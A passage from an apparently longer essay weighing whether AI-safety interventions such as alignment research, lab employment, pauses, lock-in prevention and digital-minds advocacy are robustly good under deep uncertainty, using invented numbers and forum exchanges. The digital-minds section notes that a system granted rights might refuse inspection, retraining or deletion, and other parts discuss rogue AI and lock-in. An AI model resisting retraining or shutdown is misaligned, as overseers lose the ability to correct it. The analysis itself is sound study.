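In estimate 1a, the programme makes a rogue AI two percentage points less likely. A rogue future is worth 0.7, so this subtracts 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. Benevolent futures are worth 2 and become one point more likely, which adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The first three changes listed in the ranges (−0.020, +0.010 and +0.009) sum to −0.001, so malevolent futures must become 0.001 more likely. They are worth −0.2, so this subtracts 0.0002. The "other" futures are worth nothing here. The total is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = +0.0058.

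Estimate 1b lowers the value of a benevolent future from 2 to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The gain from benevolent futures shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, and the total becomes −0.014 + 0.002 − 0.0002 = −0.0122. The programme does exactly what its funders wanted in both rows, but under 1b they were wrong to want it, because the total is negative. With the other numbers fixed, the programme breaks even when a benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as a rogue one.

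An intervention has outcome robustness if pushing its target in the intended direction would make the future better overall. The first pair is an example of how an intervention can lack it. DiGiovanni argues that even fairly benevolent people could do worse than a rogue AI, because humans might reflect less before locking in their values, cooperate less with other civilisations or be unusually stubborn about philosophy.

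The other two pairs concern implementation robustness. An intervention has this if it moves its target in the intended direction without also moving something else in a way that could outweigh the benefit. Between 2a and 2b, the programme goes from making a rogue AI half a percentage point less likely to making it half a point more likely. A rogue future is worth exactly 0 in both rows, so the loss comes from the extra rogue futures replacing "other" futures, which are worth 0.5 each. If "other" always absorbs the difference, the programme has to make a rogue AI more than 0.4 points less likely to score above 0. A programme that reduced the risk by 0.3 points would achieve its aim and still score −0.0005.

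In the last pair, the programme reduces the chance of a rogue AI by 0.2 points in both cases. In 3a, all of that probability goes to benevolent futures, while in 3b only a fifth does and the rest goes to "other" futures worth −0.2. With these values, avoiding a rogue AI helps only if more than 37.5% of that probability goes to benevolent futures.

All six rows use what DiGiovanni describes as a typical longtermist's value function, so the programme fails robustness screening even without a suffering-focused view on the list.

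Although the numbers have no data behind them, they show that a funder who finds all six rows reasonable can't call the programme better than inaction under maximality. They also show where better knowledge would matter, since each pair has a break-even point that someone could try to argue about. They can't show that the rows are reasonable. A critic who thinks a benevolent future is obviously worth more than twice a rogue one can exclude 1b, and the arithmetic gives no reason to include it.

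The ranges also can't serve as a representor on their own. If values from the different ranges could be combined freely, the net effect would run from about −0.085 to +0.092. The best result occurs when the programme makes a rogue AI one point *more* likely, because the same combination makes malevolent futures 4.6 points less likely. Few people would take that seriously as a forecast for a safety research programme. Someone has to decide which combinations are reasonable, as well as which individual numbers are, and much of the result depends on that judgement.

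### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have both given the natural reply that if people have no idea whether the undiscovered consequences are good or bad overall, they should treat the good and bad ones as balanced and decide on the consequences they can foresee. The catch-all would then add the same amount to every option and not affect the comparison, much as the murderous dictator doesn't affect the choice about the old lady.

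DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new effect would upset this balance. Suppose the campaigner for digital minds starts by assuming that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, then learns that her campaign could help misaligned AIs. This moves one bad effect from the catch-all to her list. The remaining unknowns would still balance only if the arguments for becoming more pessimistic about them exactly matched the arguments for becoming more optimistic, and there is no reason to think they do.

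Discovering a backfire risk could be a reason to expect either more or fewer undiscovered ones, as drawing balls from an urn illustrates. If an urn holds five black balls and five white ones, and someone draws a black ball and keeps it, the chance that the next ball is black falls from 1/2 to 4/9. If instead the urn holds ten balls and every possible number of black ones was equally likely at the start, drawing a black ball raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. A person who discovers a backfire risk doesn't know which urn is more like her situation, or whether she was more likely to notice such risks than other consequences.

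In the comments on the 2026 summary, Robi Rahman took this as good news, arguing that if a discovery carries information about the remaining unknowns, people should update on it and act on the better estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that it is unclear what the overall update should be. He regards this as quite different from having no information.

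His answer works against exact balance, but it leaves open how far from balance the estimates should spread. A questioner raised this in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question session held on the Forum in July 2026. The questioner used Joyce's urn of black-and-grey coins, where a credence of exactly 1/2 seems right although the coin could have any bias, and asked why the representor should then include lopsided models of the catch-all. DiGiovanni agreed about the coin. His test is to set credences as someone with precise probabilities would, and to include every function wherever the choice among them seems arbitrary. He added that people can have general reasons to expect an imbalance among unknown hypotheses without being able to name any of those hypotheses.

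The questioner then asked whether those general reasons justify an unlimited spread or only as much spread as the biases could plausibly cause. If the spread is limited, an intervention with a large enough foreseeable advantage could still come out better on every function.

### The record of past reversals

DiGiovanni's evidence that important considerations remain undiscovered is largely historical. Effective altruists have repeatedly found arguments that reversed whether their own projects seemed good or bad. Warning the public about advanced AI presumably looked robustly good to early campaigners, but it may have inspired people to found the companies now building it. In an older case from Greaves and MacAskill, a medieval altruist who cared about the distant future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea that science would matter far more. If earlier planners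 missed what mattered most, today's planners probably have too.

Ben West, a Forum participant, questioned this record in the *AMA* by asking for the clearest case of people going from confidence that an intervention was good to confidence that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. Many animal advocates presumably thought these were clearly good until they realised that people might switch to chicken or fish, which take many more animals to produce the same amount of meat. He also thought West's standard was too strict, because even people who moved from a hesitant "good" to a hesitant "bad" had relied on a verdict that one new consideration could overturn.

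West replied that people had known about these risks all along. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something risky. West remembered someone arguing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing net harm for that reason. The point about smaller animals had appeared in an essay from 2007. On this account, altruists knew about the risks but misjudged them, which isn't unawareness. West also thought the discoveries had slowed. Effective altruists used to talk constantly about undiscovered causes and considerations, and their current discussions mostly sounded to West like more precise versions of those from 2016.

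DiGiovanni answered that people had been only coarsely aware of the risks, and had given them too little weight because they couldn't picture specifically how a warning about AI would lead to a new AI company.

On that reply, the examples are still evidence about vague categories, but much less so about a catch-all full of surprises. West's description also suggests that a funder who has consistently underrated a known risk can simply give it more weight, without needing a representor. To reach incomparability, DiGiovanni must also claim that nobody can say how much more weight to give. Neither side counted the considerations that turned out not to change anything, so it's hard to say how high the rate of reversals is.

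Another participant in the *AMA* thought that effective altruism was too young to provide the evidence. A better test would look at what people attempted a thousand years ago, such as the alchemists who hoped to find eternal life and found gunpowder instead. They could hardly have assigned a probability to modern warfare. Someone who replied in the thread doubted that such examples are as strong as they look, because studies of how long historical events continue to matter tend to find weaker effects than people expect, but accepted that a shortage of past reversals wouldn't rule out future ones.

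### Everyday decisions and where the line falls

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to ordinary life, where people never have precise models and constantly overlook things. Someone deciding whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s faced a confusing, unprecedented choice and had only one attempt at it. If such people could still choose sensibly, often by trusting instincts they couldn't justify, then presumably an altruist can too.

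DiGiovanni accepts that the limits are the same in kind but argues that they differ in degree. Someone who eats a sandwich may be unaware of some way it could kill them, but they understand roughly how food works and have eaten thousands of sandwiches. An altruist who wants to improve the whole future has no comparable understanding of space colonisation by superintelligent AI and no past successes to learn from. DiGiovanni thinks a person's understanding is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He isn't sure that the emigrant's choice was justified if the aim was to make things go well over a long enough period.

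Ngo had also asked whether a theory of society as good as 20th-century economics would help. When the question came up again in the *AMA*, DiGiovanni said that enough information and modelling could in principle make people less clueless, but he suspected that this theory wouldn't be enough. A theory that forecast the next few years well wouldn't necessarily forecast the far future well, and one that captured enough of the far future directly would have to be extraordinarily complex. He guessed that people are getting slightly better at such questions, mainly because living through rapid AI progress lets them see more of what will shape the future.

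If the difference is one of degree, there must be a point at which understanding becomes too coarse. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, looks for that point by imagining a train that stops at a series of choices, each murkier than the last. At the first station, the passenger can refrain from pressing a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. At the next, they can stop a superintelligent AI that wants to wipe out humanity but might fail. Later stations replace the AI with bioengineers and then with the leaders of nuclear states, and the line eventually reaches ordinary lobbying over nuclear weapons and community building for AI safety. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but there is no clear sign of when that happens.

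The choices get harder because surviving an attack might make humanity safer, just as small fires can protect a forest from a large one. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of eventually dying out if nobody attacks it, and survivors of an attack would learn enough to cut that to 10%. If the attack has a 90% chance of killing everyone, it raises the total risk to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 91%, and anyone who wants to prevent extinction should stop it. If it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1) = 14.5%, so stopping it would raise the risk of extinction back to 20%.

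The switch comes at a success chance of about 11%, or about 6% if survivors would cut the later risk only to 15%. A funder who considers both figures reasonable should therefore find the options incomparable, on extinction risk alone, whenever the attack's chance of success is between 6% and 11%. If the funder also considers a cut to 5% reasonable, the upper limit rises to about 16%. The line between comparable and incomparable options therefore depends on endpoints that nobody can justify exactly.

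Buhler separates two conclusions. Unconditional cluelessness means that nobody could justifiably prefer one action to another in any situation, however artificial. The extinction button seems to be a counterexample. Expansive cluelessness means that people alive today cannot justifiably prefer one action to another in nearly all of their real choices. DiGiovanni defends something close to expansive cluelessness, and says that people are currently "probably" clueless about how any two actions compare.

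A commenter on the story thought the button proved little, since its description already includes the long-run result. With a real button labeled "causes extinction", people would have to decide whether to believe the label. Buhler replied with the example of the superintelligent AI, which is likely but not certain to succeed. The commenter granted that this case might work, but only because people seem to have some idea of its long-run value, which they lack in real choices.

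The woman who guides the passenger in Buhler's story always gets off well before the first realistic station, and admits that she can't say exactly where she should. That vagueness doesn't refute her, because a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. It does show how much the empirical premise covers, since one real pair of actions with a clear winner would refute it as written. Two research programmes that differ only in how much money they waste don't qualify, because in practice somebody receives the wasted money, spends it and changes other people's lives. Buhler offers no such pair, and regards the search for one as the most promising way to attack the argument.

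### The essay competition

In June 2026 the Forum announced a competition for the best critique of the argument, with a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. It received 76 essays and published a selection during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which ran from 17 to 23 August. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a researcher whose ideas DiGiovanni had drawn on. They awarded $2,500 for first place and $1,500 to each of two joint runners-up. The prize-winning essays mostly proposed other ways to decide when options look incomparable. The judges didn't award the large prize, because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

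That result is weaker evidence for the argument than it might seem. DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own work, and the other two judges had also helped to develop the case for cluelessness. He argues that there are positive grounds for expecting weighty considerations on both sides, but he wrote afterwards that several entries had instead attacked the claim that the mere possibility of unknown objections should stop people from preferring an action. The large prize remains open to anyone who can persuade the judges.

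## AI interventions put to the test

Buhler looks for two actions where one is clearly better than the other, and that search can start with the strategies that AI funders and activists already pursue. A strategy can fail robustness screening on factual or moral grounds, as in the invented example of the accident register, and some real strategies fail on both.

### Technical alignment research

Many alignment researchers work on "prosaic" alignment, meaning methods for making current kinds of AI model behave as intended. They hope to learn enough to control superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, sums up the case against this work. Critics argue that the methods are unlikely to scale to superintelligence, but that companies need them before they can release a model, so the research speeds the companies up without making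 anyone safer. They add that it reduces the chance of a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make governments pause AI development. Defenders reply that the lessons may carry over to superintelligence. At the very least, they expect the methods to make the next generation or two of models safe to use, and those models could then speed up alignment research.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general defence of safety research in a comment on MichaelStJules's post about extinction and astronomical suffering. He imagined two equally skilled teams who each get the rulebook of a complicated board game an hour before play. One team studies it, while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team's plans could turn out to be counterproductive, since it has had no feedback, but Byrnes would still bet on it. Safety research similarly only has to be better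 than not thinking about the problem in advance. For example, researchers could work out what an AI system would do if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in its memory, or if a programmer's sign error made it pursue the opposite of its intended goal.

St. Jules accepted that unpublished research seemed mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but did not accept that this made it good in expectation. Published research also reaches people with other priorities, and could either distract them or help them cooperate. St. Jules cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who kept concluding that AI-related projects were nearly as likely to do harm as good, and ended up funding mostly research and training. Byrnes replied that Muehlhauser seemed to work mainly on governance, where harmful side effects were probably more common than in technical work.

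Byrnes and St. Jules disagreed about how many technical publications are robustly good. Byrnes thought most were good on some reasonable views and harmless on the rest, which would pass the weaker form of the screening test. St. Jules thought almost all of them involved real trade-offs. The board game example doesn't settle this, because studying its rulebook can't help the other team, whereas a published safety method can help a company that is racing to develop AI. Byrnes's best examples avoid this problem, but they are narrow. St. Jules thought cosmic-ray errors were unlikely and easy to prevent, so a paper on them would be fairly clearly good but have little effect.

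Alignment research also isn't robustly good across moral views. On the suffering-focused view, preventing extinction may keep far worse futures possible. St. Jules wasn't convinced that making an AI's goals more like human goals would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create minds, but one with nearly human values might create many and get something important about them wrong. Rival AIs could also threaten to harm the beings this AI cares about.

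### Working inside a safety-minded developer

People who take safety jobs at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, hope to make those models safer and to influence company decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attracts many of them. But on 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

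In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the safety-minded staff who remain at these companies to leave. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in staff leaving because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to recruit such people to build AI that is safe by design.

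A month later, METR published evidence about how fast the race is going, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

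So a safety-minded employer can still speed up AI considerably. But METR didn't estimate how much of the acceleration came from safety staff, or how fast AI would advance if they left. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can therefore cite the review either to support trusting insiders, since the risk was low, or to question it, since the company may have missed a warning.

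Halberstadt responds to calls for a boycott by arguing that refusing a job slows nobody down. Many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and whoever takes the job instead may not care about extinction. An employee who does care can steer research towards methods that might work on superintelligence, and can later resign in protest, which would attract more attention than never having applied. Halberstadt recommends that such employees announce in advance what would make them resign.

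This argument also limits the benefit of staying. If a replacement would do the job just as well, an employee contributes only the difference that caring about extinction makes to the work. That difference might be large for someone who sets a team's research agenda and tiny for someone who runs its experiments. A group that left together would also be harder to replace than one person, so the net effect of a group leaving could be good even if the effect of one person leaving is bad, or the reverse.

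Someone could accept all of these estimates and still reach the opposite conclusion on moral grounds. They might think it wrong to help build a technology that could kill everyone, even if a less careful person would otherwise do the same work. The next argument depends on this claim about moral constraints.

### A pause or a slowdown

Pause proposals in late 2026 ranged from a single company's experiment to a worldwide halt. The Ban RSI campaign wanted to outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Its supporters demonstrated at Anthropic's IPO, and Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that they were too friendly to the company to convey any urgency. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, an essay on the EA Forum, argued that one developer should stop alone, and that its safety researchers could keep studying existing models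 and arrange access to other companies' new ones.

Nearly everyone in the debate wants a worldwide pause if they can get one. They disagree about actions that might make a pause more likely but would leave the world worse off if it didn't happen. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) opposes one such action, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander calls the worldwide pause Plan A. The backup is Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead over the others. When superintelligence is close, they stop, use the lead for alignment research and release their system just before their rivals catch up. Alexander thinks SURA would destroy the chance of carrying out Plan C while adding little or nothing to the chance of Plan A.

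Whether a wave of resignations helps or harms could depend on a single percentage point that nobody can measure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Without a pause, Plan C gives a 30% chance. The overall chance of survival is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 36%. Now suppose the resignations raise the chance of a pause to 12% but weaken the teams on which Plan C depends. If Plan C's chance of success falls to 29%, overall survival rises to 36.3%, but if it falls to 28%, overall survival drops to 35.4%.

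In his reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a fully executed SURA would hurt Plan C, but thinks the effect of a few more resignations isn't obvious. He expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C, though he says it's unclear whether they would help or hurt. So a leading supporter of resignations doesn't treat them as robustly good either.

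Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version of a unilateral pause with a smaller downside. One company stops capability research on terms it defines itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. METR's figures help to estimate how much of its lead the company could lose. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for two months would normally have four months left. If AI help doubles its rival's pace, the rival makes up four months during the pause, leaving a lead of two. The remaining lead would be 3.8 months if the rival worked at 1.1 times its old pace, and 0.2 months at 2.9 times. However, METR measured Anthropic's pace, and a rival might be slower. The same figures also make a pause look more urgent, because they suggest that less time remains for safety work.

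History gives some reason to doubt that others would follow. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. But several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Bengio writes that two of them gave speeches to the UN Security Council much like Bengio's own. Those speeches show that campaigners can change what executives say, but Bengio thinks the executives haven't acted on their words.

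A pause in AI development lasting decades would postpone any medical benefits of AI until many people now alive had died. Someone who gives those people priority could reject a pause on moral grounds while agreeing that it reduces the risk of extinction.

### Preventing a bad lock-in

Shiller argues that the effects of routine acts fade, but his argument doesn't apply to lock-in, so preventing a bad lock-in looks like an ideal target. If lock-in is just a few years away, planners need only foresee it and know which outcome is better, without forecasting the distant future in detail. Greaves and MacAskill have defended strategies of this kind, and DiGiovanni considers the approach one of the strongest in theory.

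DiGiovanni's objection concerns both steps. Planners picture the possible outcomes only coarsely, and they have no experience of shaping a superintelligence's values. The four-futures calculation showed how these doubts can reverse an estimate, but a simpler example of DiGiovanni's grants the planners much more. An intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from a rogue AI to benevolent humans, and one point from a rogue AI to malevolent humans. Everyone agrees that benevolent humans are better than a rogue AI and that a rogue AI is better than malevolent humans. The net effect is

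0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent).

If the first difference is worth 1 and the second is worth 2, the intervention scores 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08. If benevolent humans are only 0.1 better than a rogue AI and the second difference is still 2, it scores 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. The planners can't tell whether they are helping, even though they know the ranking and move ten times as much probability in the right direction as in the wrong one.

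Real attempts to avoid a bad lock-in can also increase the danger of one. DiGiovanni gives the example of helping the United States win the AI race, which might strengthen liberal democratic values but could also make a misaligned AI more likely. Plan C raises a similar problem. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts in practice to the more openly nationalistic plan of racing ahead because "we are the good guys". Buterin borrows a distinction from an older essay by Alexander between logical debate, which favours whoever is right, and violence, which works equally well for anyone. Racing to build superintelligence first is closer to violence, because any group convinced of its own good intentions can adopt the same plan.

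Buterin's point is partly moral. People disagree about which lock-ins would be bad, so a group that prevents what it considers a catastrophe by securing its own values may cause what others consider one. An effort to prevent *any* group from locking in its values would avoid that objection, but it would still need to restrain every developer at once, which raises the same uncertainties as a pause.

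### Advocacy for digital minds

Digital minds might one day greatly outnumber humans. Campaigners for their welfare want protective laws and habits in place before an industry that mistreats them develops. The best precedent for the campaigners' case is factory farming. Judging the past two centuries by human welfare alone would miss an enormous amount of animal suffering, and the farms became much harder to challenge once economies depended on them.

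As DiGiovanni's example of the digital-minds campaigner showed, the campaign's most worrying side effect is that human sympathy could help misaligned AIs gain power. The conflict between AI rights and human control is hard to avoid, because developers must be able to inspect, retrain and delete a system to keep it under control, and a system with rights might be entitled to refuse.

Whether the campaign does good or harm also depends on two moral questions. The first is whether AI systems have experiences that matter. If they don't, protecting them has downsides and no direct benefit. The second is how to weigh suffering against happiness, so people who agree that AI systems matter may still disagree about the result. Suppose a society has 100 digital minds, of which ten suffer and the rest are happy. A successful campaign halves the share that suffers to 5%, but it also makes people comfortable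 with creating digital minds, and their number grows to 300. Now 15 suffer and 285 are happy. If each happy mind counts as +1 and each suffering one as −1, the total rises from 80 to 270. The outcome is therefore better on the total view, but worse on a suffering-focused view because five more minds suffer.

### Peace, better institutions and the altruist of 1800

Some altruists respond to these reversals by choosing broader aims. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagined an effective altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen most of what would matter later, but might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were important. Promoting them may have been close to the best available choice then, so it may be among the best choices now. For AI, this reasoning would favour better relations between the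 United States and China, or governments that can respond sensibly to surprises.

The argument has the great advantage that it can be tested against the past. Nobody can check how today's strategies will perform in the far future, but people can check which past strategies worked despite their users' ignorance. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but considers it very weak. Peace and reflection helped over two centuries on Earth because economic and social forces largely determined how people lived. An impartial altruist must also consider how superintelligent AIs might colonise space, and history doesn't show how peace in the 21st century would affect that.

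The result also depends on which past aims count as similar to the altruist's. Promoting philosophy in 1800 looks like a success when judged by human welfare in the following centuries, but modern philosophy was a disaster when judged by the salvation of souls, which many people in 1800 thought far more important. The altruist's aim is secular, like human welfare, but its stakes are enormous, like those of salvation.

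Whether those two centuries went well is open to dispute. Dictators also reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas, including utopian ones, and stable societies built factory farms. A moral view that gives animals enough weight might therefore count the rise of peaceful, prosperous societies as a loss so far. Stable, prosperous countries can also afford to develop AI faster, which adds a difficulty in the case of AI.

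The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason to favour broad aims. An argument with many steps can fail at any of them, so strategies that rest on short, simple arguments should be more reliable. If each step has a 70% chance of holding, a particular five-step effect has only a 17% chance of occurring (0.7⁵).

DiGiovanni replies that there may be far more long chains than short ones. If every effect can lead to three others, one first-step effect has 81 possible fifth-step effects. If each has a 17% chance of occurring, about 14 of them should occur. They might cancel out, but DiGiovanni's case against symmetry applies to them as much as to other unknown effects. So an argument's simplicity is a reason to believe its conclusion, such as that peace will save lives this century, but a much weaker reason to think that peace's other effects will be small or balanced.

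Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who co-founded GiveWell, has proposed a related method called cluster thinking. A decision-maker consults several models of the world and gives less weight to any that seem likely to be missing something important. This protects against relying too heavily on one fragile argument. DiGiovanni objects that the problem remains, because the decision-maker still needs to know how a strategy performs in the least incomplete model, and even that model may omit most of what matters.

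### Building influence

If today's altruists can't tell which actions are good, they might try to ensure that wiser people with similar values can act later. DiGiovanni divides this capacity-building into high-footprint and low-footprint forms. High-footprint forms include building a movement, promoting values, making civilisation wiser and gaining influence over how companies or governments develop AI. The intuitive case for them is that the more power people with good aims have in the future, the better the future should be, whatever its details.

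DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can reliably increase something as vague as "power for good values". That power might mean access to advanced AI, influence over governments, ideas that spread easily, bargaining strength, the ability to lock in values, or protection from catastrophe. An action can increase one of these and reduce another. For example, building a movement around AI risk could attract capable safety researchers but also interest ambitious people in building the technology, as early warnings about AI may have done.

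High-footprint work also raises a moral problem, because a movement that gives more power to people with the total view gives relatively less to people who want to prevent suffering first. Each group could see the other's success as harmful, even if they agreed about its effects. A movement devoted to careful thinking in general would avoid some of this, but its members would still use what they learned to pursue their own values.

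### Saving, learning and waiting

Low-footprint capacity-building is meant to keep the benefits of building capacity while affecting the outside world as little as possible. An altruist might save money, study important questions, share the results selectively and get to know a few influential people with very similar priorities. Its main attraction is option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more information arrives. A foundation that saves its money instead of spending it on a pause campaign could later pay for such a campaign, alignment research or something that nobody has yet thought of.

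For the foundation with ten million dollars, saving is the baseline, so it can't be better than inaction. The intervention to test in its case is saving most of the money and spending some on finding out what to do with the rest. For an individual who would otherwise spend the money on holidays, saving it for altruistic purposes counts as an intervention.

DiGiovanni agrees that someone who saves their money now might later find an intervention that looks good given what they know then. But the decision to save has to be good by today's estimates, and saving could have bad side effects too. Other people may copy the saver and hold back money they would have given to something urgent that turns out to be extremely valuable. Similarly, an altruist who spends evenings looking for a robust intervention instead of reading about virtue ethics may end up attempting something worse than they otherwise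 would have.

DiGiovanni admits that these worries look like hand-wringing, but he thinks they seem trivial only because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend and treat their future selves as perfect extensions of their present ones. Option value also disappears if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone knows how to fix it, or if the people who inherit the money don't share the saver's values.

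Magnus Vinding, an ethicist who entered the essay competition, thinks the worry about future selves is much smaller than DiGiovanni suggests. How much people change is a psychological question that researchers have studied, not a question about the far future. Studies that follow the same adults over time find that personal values are fairly stable and that concern for others tends to increase with age. Abdul Sattar Edhi, for instance, spent 65 years building Pakistan's largest network of orphanages and shelters. Vinding also points out that people's values can improve. It is therefore reasonable to expect that savers will still want to help in ten years, though this evidence doesn't bear on whether they will succeed.

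Vinding's main reply is that unawareness is a reason to build capacity. A discovery that reverses altruists' conclusions threatens any project that depends on one detailed account of how it will help, such as a campaign for a particular law, but a person with savings and time to think can use the discovery. This readiness is more valuable when more remains to be discovered. Vinding adds that past discoveries have changed whether many large projects seemed good or bad, but have seldom done so for saving and research.

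In the discussion that followed, DiGiovanni answered that being able to use new discoveries doesn't help if other effects are likely to matter more. His main objection was that any real programme of saving or research might influence the future that civilisation gets locked into, and that nobody understands these influences well enough to say the benefit outweighs them. The particular examples about copying and virtue ethics were not his main concern.

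Vinding grants that such side effects are very plausibly large, and even that any capacity-building strategy is in a sense highly non-robust. But he thinks altruists can still have reason to prefer such a strategy, because one option can be better than another to a degree without being better on every reasonable estimate. His defence therefore depends on replacing maximality, and he doesn't claim that low-footprint capacity-building passes robustness screening.

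Another contributor to the Forum found it absurd that learning should be no better than acting at random. They appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying alive, learning and gathering resources. They argued that if some possible state of knowledge would let an altruist choose well, taking steps towards it should be worthwhile. The contributor also asked what makes impartial altruism so different from other goals, and whether an AI whose goal was to fill the universe with paperclips would be just as clueless.

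Part of the answer is that an impartial altruist's goal covers effects on everyone. A chess player who studies openings may neglect a friend, vote differently or have children later, but none of this affects whether the study improves their chess. An impartial altruist would have to count all of these side effects. A paperclip maximiser would be in a similar position, since anything that changed the course of civilisation could also change the number of paperclips.

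Learning can also leave people less able to decide. St. Jules reported that one of the main effects of learning about some risks of astronomical suffering was greater cluelessness about almost every intervention. Philosophers who work with imprecise probabilities call a formal version of this effect "dilation", and the forum contributor acknowledged it as a complication.

For example, someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result, and a funder can take a bet that pays 1.2 for heads and loses 1 for tails. The bet's expected value is (0.5 × 1.2) − 0.5 = +0.1 on every probability function in the funder's representor. Then a reliable friend who knows whether an AI treaty will hold looks at the coin and says, "It's heads if the treaty will hold, and tails if it won't." The funder's credence that the treaty will hold runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so their credence in heads must now cover the same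 range, and the bet's expected value runs from −0.78 to +0.98. True information has turned a bet that was better than nothing into one that is incomparable with nothing. The same would have happened if the friend had said the coin was tails if the treaty would hold and heads if it wouldn't, so the funder could foresee the problem and might even pay to avoid hearing what the friend has to say.

This shows that learning isn't guaranteed to help a person who follows maximality, but not that it usually fails to help. Most research doesn't tie a well-understood question to a badly understood one so neatly. The more serious question is whether the side effects of an evening's study are large and systematic, or nearly symmetrical, like those of choosing between two similar roads to work. If they are nearly symmetrical, even a small chance of finding a much better intervention could outweigh them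 on every function. That benefit would far exceed the small improvements that fail to make a wide range of values entirely positive, since a discovery could change how the altruist spends a whole career or fortune.

DiGiovanni has given reasons to doubt the symmetry, for example that research tends to change which strategies come to mind. But he hasn't estimated how strong these effects are, and Vinding hasn't shown that they are small. This is the least settled of the disputes about individual strategies, and progress on it seems more likely for private study than for projects that require changing a government or an industry.

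Another objection to waiting is that some opportunities disappear, and the people who needed help may die in the meantime. A commenter on Vinding's essay weighed this against the possible savings. Waiting can make a project far cheaper, as AI has already done for software that once needed large teams. If the cost of a research project halves every year, money saved for two years buys four times as much. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the chance that the opportunity disappears is below 75%, because at 75% the expected amount is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as the money buys today. The commenter noted that this works only if the cost would fall without anyone paying for the early, expensive work.

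METR's findings strengthen both sides of this comparison. If AI speeds up research generally, the money saved will buy more, but a lock-in may also come sooner. An altruist who expected ten years to learn and then act may have only five. This is a particular problem for low-footprint strategies, because the savings must eventually be spent, and the projects available then may well be the ones that fail the test now.

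### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | On facts | On morals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | fails where it helps companies release models sooner; disputed for narrow results | fails: survival may allow more suffering |
| Working inside a safety-minded developer | fails: may add more speed than safety | disputed: a constraint may forbid taking part |
| Pause or slowdown | fails: may hand the lead to less careful developers | fails: delays benefits to people now alive |
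| Preventing a bad lock-in | fails: may make a worse lock-in more likely | fails: people disagree about which lock-ins are bad |
| Advocacy for digital minds | fails: may help misaligned AIs gain power | fails: depends on whether AI systems matter, and on how to count suffering |
| Peace and better institutions | fails: past success may not carry over | disputed: depends on the weight of animal suffering |
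| Capacity-building, high-footprint | fails: may attract people who speed up AI | fails: strengthens some values at the expense of others |
| Capacity-building, low-footprint | disputed: nobody knows how large the side effects are | disputed: depends on whose values the savings will serve |

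## The argument that constraints against harm forbid almost everything

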